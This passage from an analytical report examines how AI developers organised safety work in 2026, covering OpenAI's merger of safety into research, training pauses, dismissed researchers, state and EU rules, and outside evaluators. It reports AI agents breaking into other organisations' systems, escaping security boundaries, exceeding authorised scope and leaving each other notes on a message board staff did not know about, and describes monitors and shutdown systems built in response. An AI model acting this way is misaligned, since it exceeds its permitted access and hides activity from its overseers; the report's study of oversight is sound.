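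Extra staff and time did not solve every problem. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. The larger gap was in evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran for Anthropic. In April, the month the security effort began, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during one of these evaluations, and Anthropic did not notice for about three months. The office of Representative Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested it would ever have found the incidents on its own. Anthropic has acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment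 this severe.

After the incidents, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to stop models from probing or escaping them. Some of the environments were still paused at the end of August.

The borrowed engineers worked on dangers that the security team already knew about. More people can speed up repairs to known problems, but they won't find others unless somebody can see where those problems occur. Here that meant checking the records of evaluations in other firms' computer systems, which Anthropic generally reviewed only in samples and after the fact.

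### Lost knowledge and missing records

Companies that break up a safety team nearly always promise that the work will continue elsewhere, usually closer to the people who build the models or products. This is a reasonable plan given what is known about timing, provided that the staff keep the hours and authority to do the work. An evaluator who joins a product group might spend her first month testing the product, until a feature falls behind schedule and her new manager asks her to help. A year later, the company may still count her among its safety staff even if she does little safety work.

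Several of these teams ended when their leaders left. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and its AGI Readiness team when Brundage resigned. Google split its Responsible Innovation team after the team's head gave up the post. A company whose finance director resigns will hire another rather than close the department, so these safety teams probably depended more on their leaders' standing than on any rule that required their work.

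When such people leave, they take knowledge with them. An experienced evaluator may know which test gives false alarms, why the company rejected a certain safeguard two years ago and which manager promised to fix a fault after launch. She also knows whom to call. Ethics workers in the 2022 interviews described how reorganisations cut those ties even for people who stay. OpenAI has lost an unusual number of people with this kind of knowledge. In addition to those who left in 2024, Heidecke had left by August 2026, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. David Robinson, who was the lead writer of Astra's system card according to Zvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, left in the autumn. Some of this knowledge survives at other companies, since Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, but that doesn't help whoever inherits their files at OpenAI.

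There is little public evidence of how reassignments affected the safety work itself. Companies rarely publish how much computing time a safety team used before and after a move, or how many launches the team changed. Headcounts are hard to compare because they can include people with other duties, as did most of the nearly 350 people in Microsoft's total. Much of the press coverage relies on former or unhappy employees, who may know the most but also have grievances, while the companies' replies come from spokespeople with an interest in calling every change routine. Reorganisations also tend to coincide with new models and tougher competition, which could cause a later failure even without the reorganisation.

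A company that dissolves a team could easily settle part of the argument by publishing a list of the team's tasks and the new owner of each. A year later, reporters could ask those owners whether they were still doing the work.

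## OpenAI after July 2026: what the reassignment changed

OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a developer putting its safety work under new management. Wired reported the change on 10 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. Over the following months, reporters, outside investigators and OpenAI itself published far more about the company's handling of safety than a management change would normally prompt.

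### The new reporting line

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Glaese became vice-president of research and safety, a new post. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, a job that covered alignment and testing for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. By 18 August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

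Chen's reason for the merger was to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions. This is the usual argument for embedding, and it is a good one when late testing is the problem. Glaese could change a training run and its tests together without having to persuade another department. But if a safety finding delays her researchers by three weeks, she is responsible for the delay as well as for safety. Anyone on her staff who disagrees with how she balances the two has to appeal to someone above her.

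OpenAI's safety organisation was probably not very independent before the merger either, which limits how much the merger can have changed. Stan counts the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put the organisation under a research lead.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risk, including research and monitoring. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing. Engadget mentioned staff cuts, but Constantin (2026) found no sign that anyone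 had lost a job in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web noted in an update that the *Financial Times* had described much the same arrangement. The two sides therefore agree that different people lead the different subjects, but disagree about whether those people are still a team.

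Three specialists under one head can work as a team if they meet every week, share a budget and sign a single report on each model. Otherwise, they may work separately. Suppose a new model falls just short of the danger thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each specialist correctly reports that the model has not crossed the threshold in their area. But a model that is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving itself may be more dangerous than either result suggests, so somebody has to be responsible for reading the two reports together.

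Constantin concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain and the cross-company Safety Advisory Group could each have one. But Jain presumably also has Heidecke's other responsibilities, which would leave her less time for catastrophic risk than the head of a dedicated team would have.

One early result favours OpenAI. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its staff were therefore still assessing catastrophic risk and still willing to report a finding that went against the company's commercial interests. However, they had probably begun that work under the old arrangement, and a cybersecurity specialist can answer this kind of question without the other two specialists.

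In October OpenAI also brought back Aleksander Madry, who had led Preparedness until mid-2024 and left the company in May 2026. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he returned to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how the pace and consequences of AI progress should shape the company's strategy. Madry knows the tests and senior people listen to him, so he could supply some of the missing overview. But his influence seems to depend on his personal standing, and several of OpenAI's earlier safety teams did not outlast their leaders. No further change to the reporting lines appears to have become public by early December 2026.

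### What the merger should have changed

Supporters of the merger expect safety staff to gain influence by working closer to research, while critics expect them to lose the freedom to object. Outsiders can look for signs of either outcome.

| | If integration gives influence | If integration removes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | They stop or reshape releases, even for faults that outsiders have not noticed | They change little unless a scandal forces the company to act |
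| Training | Safety staff can set conditions before a run continues | Research leaders decide first and consult safety staff later |
| Dissent | Staff can criticise research plans at little risk | Criticising research plans becomes more dangerous for a career |
| Overall risk | One executive sees research plans and safety results together | Nobody outside research sees the whole picture |

Both views could be right. Glaese might act quickly on a test result that fits her plans for a model but be much less patient with someone who thinks the plans themselves are wrong. The merger would then look like a success if judged by the number of delayed launches, but might look like a failure in a survey of staff.

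### The break-in had begun before the merger

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, days after Chen's memo. A new reporting line could hardly have changed how the company supervised its evaluations by then. OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months and leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

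The failure to notice them therefore occurred mainly under the old structure. OpenAI had mainly monitored the internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The break-in slightly supports Chen's argument that safety staff needed to be involved earlier. It also makes his reorganisation very hard to evaluate, because nearly every safety measure OpenAI took in the following months could have been a response to the break-in.

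### The August pause

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could restart safely. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the account. Forkast quoted Glaese as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

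The company also gave its safety staff a new role in stopping dangerous work. Automated monitors pass suspicious model activity to more powerful monitors, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems likely to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

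This reverses the burden of proof that safety leads have usually faced at launch meetings. A doubt that nobody can resolve in half an hour is now enough to stop a training run, and the safety lead doesn't have to show that anyone would be harmed. However, OpenAI describes the three teams as acting together and doesn't say what happens if the researchers are satisfied and the safety staff are not. Glaese or one of her superiors would presumably have to settle it.

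OpenAI put resources behind the change. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. When the company began moving work into new, more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment projects. A safety team with priority access to scarce computing is less peripheral than one that has to borrow time from another department.

All this fits the idea that integration gives safety staff more influence, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause. If that description is right, part of the August slowdown came from a rule that was written more than a year before the merger and would have applied regardless of whom Jain reported to.

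In its own explanation, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra but does not mention the reorganisation. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in a later interview with Fortune, Sam Altman called the break-in the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

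### The September pause

OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network restrictions, so the escape on 20 September suggests the repairs were weak. The company responded with an 11-day halt, which was broader than strictly necessary, since it could have stopped only the run that had gone wrong.

In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It added that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Outsiders have no figure for what the company lost, but 11 days without training its best models is a substantial setback, and safety staff with no influence would not have obtained the pause.

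The company has since built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. According to ITHome, it is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown procedure. Because the August procedure allows up to an hour for the alert and the investigation, nearly all the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to stop.

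### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model it had planned to release in October, after testers reported that it was not good enough. This is better evidence for the merger than either pause, because OpenAI acted on test results and the model had not broken into anything.

Accounts differ on how bad the results were. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman played this down in a CNBC interview, reported in Greek by reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*. He said the model was slightly worse on some safety evaluations, attributed the decision to an excess of caution, and said it involved no big, frightening risk.

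If Altman is right, the decision is impressive. In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers felt that something was off, and 17 months later it held back a flagship model because of a slightly worse score. If the newspaper's account is closer to the truth, the decision took less courage. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly gone where they had no permission to go that summer, so a new model with the same tendency would have been very hard to defend.

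The decision also left most of the company's release programme intact. OpenAI's safety posts that autumn included a report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The company therefore lost less than the word "shelved" suggests, though that doesn't make the decision a token one, since a safety team ought to be able to stop one model without stopping everything.

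It is unclear who first recommended holding the model back. An evaluator on Jain's staff may have insisted on it, or Altman may have read the scores and decided he did not want another scandal. Both would look the same in a press report, but only the first would mean that the safety function had gained influence.

### Safety reviews between stages

In September, OpenAI called for safety documentation during training. By 18 November, when the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that call had become closer to a general rule. The company divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

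On paper, this rule makes safety review a mainstreamed function. OpenAI also described red teaming that starts during research, in which groups of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to avoid. Engineers can use the results to change the research systems long before they have a launch date to meet.

The policy is weaker on who checks the reviewers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. A research leader in a hurry could read "may" as permission to skip that step. If the people who run a project can also decide that its review needs no second opinion, the review could become a formality. OpenAI may yet tighten this in its planned framework for safety cases.

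### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been pressing the company on how future models should reason. Wang had signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

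Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that do more of their thinking internally. Current reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's staff read this text to find out what the agents had been doing at Hugging Face. Some developers were discussing such designs, which could make models more capable but would leave people with less to read. Balesni circulated a proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

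On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique of this kind. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began looking for a leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes what followed. Security staff suspected the three researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

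OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the decisions.

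The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' records, so some of Korbak's contact with him was part of the investigation. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

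Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately. The spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

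Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has seen the phones and the results of its inquiry, and it has a fair reason not to publish personnel matters. Almost any company would fire people for a real leak of model designs. But OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that employees no longer knew what contact with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI could publish those policies without disclosing anything about the three people.

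### The effect on those who stayed

The dismissals, justified or not, can discourage other employees from sharing findings with METR. An evaluator might find something odd in an agent's records and think METR should see it. If she believes her colleagues were dismissed over a leak, she will stay off Signal and otherwise work as before. But if she believes nobody knows why they were dismissed, she may ask her manager first, wait for an answer and send METR less than she would have in August.

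Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. The researchers made a similar claim in a letter to OpenAI's board members, its safety committees and another advisory council, and asked for rules that protect this kind of work. OpenAI replied that debates about safety happen there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical". Both accounts could be true if people argue freely in meetings but no longer dare to do so outside the company.

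When OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November, it set rules for their contact with employees. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The rule has the clarity Korbak wanted, but an employee worried about her job now knows that her employer will hear of the conversation.

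The *Journal* reported friction inside OpenAI over how much METR should see, and the merger may have contributed to it. Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. An executive responsible only for safety might have taken Korbak's side and left someone from research to protect the intellectual property. Glaese was responsible for both, so there may have been no one of her rank to argue for wider access.

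Still, the evidence linking the dismissals to the merger is weak. The inquiry came from the company's security investigators, who would have looked for a leak under any reporting line. AI developers also commonly keep their designs secret. When Anthropic gave METR's staff wide access to its systems in the autumn, it told employees not to share model architectures.

OpenAI later adopted a position close to the one Balesni had argued for. In November Pachocki proposed common limits on AI development that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, as Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI wrote in its 30 November essay that the criteria for the first limit should focus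 on whether people can still monitor the models.

Balesni may not have influenced this, because Pachocki had voiced a similar worry in September. If Balesni did, OpenAI treated his argument better than it treated him. Even when a company accepts a safety researcher's conclusion, its treatment of that researcher can make colleagues afraid to draw conclusions of their own.

### Why it is hard to say what the merger caused

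The merger was one of several changes at OpenAI within a few months. The break-in was the most obvious. Astra's capabilities triggered an existing rule. Altman was preparing to take the company public and had told staff to drop "side quests". ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) relayed an interview in which he admitted to "missteps". At the end of September, OpenAI signed a White House accord that included independent assessment of its safety controls.

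A stock market listing can make a company more or less cautious. Investors want growth, which favours quick launches and fewer teams without a product. They also dislike lawsuits and public scandals, which favours holding back a risky model. Altman said he would be willing to tell investors that the company had to act against their financial interest for the good of humanity. The pauses give this some support, but when he said it, another accident could also have damaged the listing.

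On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the suit unfair. OpenAI announced its agreements with the outside assessors the same day. It had already said on 9 October that it was finalising those contracts, so the shared date is not evidence that the lawsuit prompted them.

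The pauses are weak evidence about whether the merger gave safety staff more influence, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. After a break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face, she would expect a pause with a probability of 90% if safety staff had gained influence and 80% if they hadn't. When the pause happens, her confidence that they gained influence rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If she thinks shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was twice as likely with more influence as without it, that decision raises her confidence to about 69%. But if she believes Altman would have shelved the model anyway to avoid a scandal, it stays at 53%.

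A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that the incidents mattered more than the merger. Anthropic did not reorganise in the same way that July, but it also paused work after accidents like OpenAI's. It suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and these two were watching each other closely.

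OpenAI's internal records could distinguish the merger's effect from that of other factors. For each model or training run before and after 10 July, they would show when safety staff first objected, what the staff asked for, and what Glaese or her superiors decided. If California's lawsuit reaches discovery, the state's lawyers may obtain some of those records.

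## Responsibilities set by law and outside evaluators

A company can rewrite its own safety rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A legal duty might give safety staff backing that their managers cannot take away, because the company can't rewrite the law.

Suppose a product manager wants to cut the testing of a new model from 20 days to five. If the 20 days are only company practice, she has to persuade the head of evaluations, and the launch date will help her case. If the company must also report to a regulator how long the testers had, she can still cut the time, but somebody has to write "five days" in the report, and a false figure could bring a fine. The report also has a due date, so the launch has to wait for the testers' work, and no manager can waive the date or the fine.

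The testers gain more influence if the report needs something only they can supply. If lawyers can write it from existing documents, the lawyers gain that influence instead. OpenAI's legal department, for example, already runs the process for changing the company's governance framework.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer under the Dodd-Frank Act became no safer. But Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that some diversity programmes worked better at employers under federal affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of complying. The difference may be that an affirmative action plan includes yearly goals, whereas a bank could meet the Dodd-Frank requirement just by appointing someone.

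### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not start enforcing them until a year later, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. The code of practice explains how to meet these duties, but it is voluntary, and a company can comply another way.

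The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company can satisfy the part on internal organisation by assigning four responsibilities:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
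- The executives who run research or product development own the risk, because their work creates it.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risk and has it assessed. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether all this is adequate.

This is close to the three lines model that Schuett recommended for AI companies. OpenAI's merger of research and safety only partly fits that model, because Mia Glaese, who heads both, could own the risk but could not also be the executive who monitors it. Anthropic has the same difficulty because it made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer. Either company could name someone else to monitor risk, or defend a different division of responsibilities.

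The company's leaders must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A written requirement is useful because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, and Columbia's safety staff could not pay for their own analyses.

The code is more specific about what testers need. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Testers should have enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

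The company then has to send the EU's AI Office a report describing what access and resources its testers had and how the company decided to go ahead. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it can't delay submitting its reasons for going ahead.

An evaluator who gets six days can therefore remind her manager that the AI Office will read how little time she had. Her position is weaker than it sounds, because the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum. The AI Office also needs staff who can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In 2025 the chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that urgent deadlines left nobody in the unit free to study where the technology was going.

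### California's published promises

California's SB 53 has been binding law since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a company that doesn't comply.

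California's SB 53 leaves the organisation of safety work mostly to the companies. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a company's framework has to describe its danger thresholds, safeguards, governance practices and use of outside assessors. The law firm adds that the bill followed a state policy blueprint that favoured standard disclosures over detailed controls. A company whose safety officer has no power can therefore comply with this requirement by describing the officer's job accurately. SB 53 does not require the company to give the officer more power, though publication might embarrass it into doing so.

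The law's protections for employees help more directly. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, is critical overall but welcomes the secure channel for reporting concerns, the protection for reports made inside the company and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace. A tester whose manager ignores her can use such a channel without first having to persuade anyone at a launch meeting.

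### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its largest duties apply from 2028 to developers that train the biggest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

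The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. The word "empowerment" should make it harder for a company to comply by only giving someone a title. An auditor who takes that word seriously would ask how often the head of safety has objected to a release, what happened next, and who sets the head of safety's budget. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy with sensitive parts removed.

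The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. It doesn't have to test a model, so a company could pass with a framework that requires too little. The law may even encourage weak frameworks, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own, which makes a vague promise safer than an exact one. For example, a company that guarantees testers 20 days and gives them six has broken the law, but if it had promised "adequate time", the auditor would have to argue about what that means.

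The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The company in the earlier example, which gains $100 million from each week on sale, would earn $1 million in about 100 minutes. It would have more to fear from publicity or several violations at once.

This Illinois law gives some rights only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling a state or federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the law or poses a specific danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the investigation. Directors and senior officers see the reports at least every quarter, but anyone accused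 in a report doesn't see that report.

The clause does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it would not cover contacts with METR like those of the researchers OpenAI dismissed. A catastrophe must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a tester fears that a chatbot will harm users one at a time, this clause protects them only if the company is also breaking the law.

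The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and caused no known catastrophe, would have to be reported in Illinois only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

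### A voluntary accord in Washington

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which creates no legal duties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company sets up controls over its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything.

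The fourth layer could improve the position of safety staff at OpenAI, whose board committee has relied on briefings from the company's leaders. Under the accord, such a committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors. A tester's finding could then reach the board without passing through the chief executive's summary.

However, Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration has since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited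 AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties enforceable since August 2026 | In force | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Signed, with details still to settle |
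| Who holds responsibility | Board committee, risk owners, separate monitor and internal auditor | Whoever the company chooses and describes | Whoever the company chooses, with an auditor assessing their power | Internal checking team and board committee |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company describes any it uses | Annual audit | Auditor or evaluator |
| Penalty | Set by the AI Act, whose enforcers can also recall a model | Civil penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

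### Outside evaluators need an invitation

Before release, only the developer has the model, so it chooses which third-party evaluators may test it, for how long and with what kind of access. It can also require them to keep some findings confidential.

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a usage limit, which they reach before they can run a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

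Outside evaluators don't work for the AI developer, but their employers depend on it for access to models. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not get access to the next model, and it can see this without being threatened. It may therefore leave out a doubtful finding or accept a short test without complaint. Boeing's certifying staff were under similar pressure because they worried about the next round of layoffs.

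Cost also limits what outside evaluators can test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before testing began. One developer told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

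The EU code would change several of these terms for companies that follow it. They have to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, with the same sort of access, time and computing as their own testers. A company can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a company could often use the second exception honestly. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

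The code requires companies to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to a model after its release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. If an evaluator follows the company's disclosure procedure, the company may not retaliate in court or by technical means, and it normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code does not oblige a company to invite the same evaluator again, so Chan's problem remains.

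Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, objected to the focus on release, arguing that a capable, misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents had just shown. Outside evaluators would then need access months before there is a product to assess, which requires more trust from the developer or a stronger legal right of access.

### The promise to embed evaluators

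In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, whether or not rivals did the same. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded outsider is a form of the mixed arrangement, since she works beside the developers but answers to someone else. Her presence during training could also answer Hobbhahn's objection. But her position depends on a voluntary agreement, and her employer may want to keep its place inside the company as much as it once wanted access to the next model.

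Both companies have started to deliver, Anthropic by opening its systems to METR's staff and OpenAI through its November agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI's rule on contact with unapproved employees reduces the benefit, because embedded staff learn a lot from unplanned conversations.

By early December, neither arrangement had run long enough to show what happens when an outsider wants to delay a release. The most informative test will be whether an evaluator who publishes a finding the company disputes is still working inside the company six months later. If so, the pledge is worth more than the access alone suggests.

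### Edelman on visible compliance

The main objection to all these duties comes from a study of civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to examine how employers responded to the ban on discrimination at work. The law did not clearly define what compliance involved. Many organisations created visible equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules, but it was much less certain whether these changed who got hired and promoted.

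Edelman thought this response was likely when a law is vague, governs procedures more than results, and has weak enforcement. The AI texts have all three weaknesses to some degree. The terms "appropriate" resources and "substantially complied" leave a company room to decide what it must do. SB 53 and SB 315 mostly regulate documents, and nobody can yet measure the result that matters. The fines in Illinois are small.

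She also argues that organisations shape what a law comes to mean, by copying each other's offices and procedures until these become the accepted picture of compliance. Something similar could happen with AI audits. If the first companies satisfy Illinois with a short visit and a checklist, later auditors may treat that as good practice, and a regulator who wants more would have to explain why the whole industry's practice is inadequate.

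Symbolic offices may still be useful, because the people who work in them may believe in the job and use the law to press for more. This may explain Kalev and colleagues' more hopeful results. But a safety officer in that position still relies on persuasion, as the ethics workers of 2022 did, though the officer has somewhat better arguments.

### Red teaming as reassurance

In a related criticism, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that red teaming and alignment training have made companies' safety claims acceptable to the public without making them true. In their view, these tools can't provide the guarantees policymakers want, so companies rely instead on routines that manage people's unease.

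Spelda and Stritecky start with training, where the people who rate a model's answers are inconsistent and see only some of the possible answers. The system that learns from their ratings can generalise them wrongly. Red teamers look for the gaps, but they can't look everywhere. Spelda and Stritecky compare this with ordinary software, where the number of paths through a program grows exponentially. A program with 40 yes-or-no choices in a row has about 1.1 trillion paths, which a computer running a million tests a second could cover in 13 days. With 60 choices, it would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore have to predict from a sample, without knowing how the remaining errors are distributed.

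Attackers can also undo some of the work afterwards. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples broke a model's alignment.

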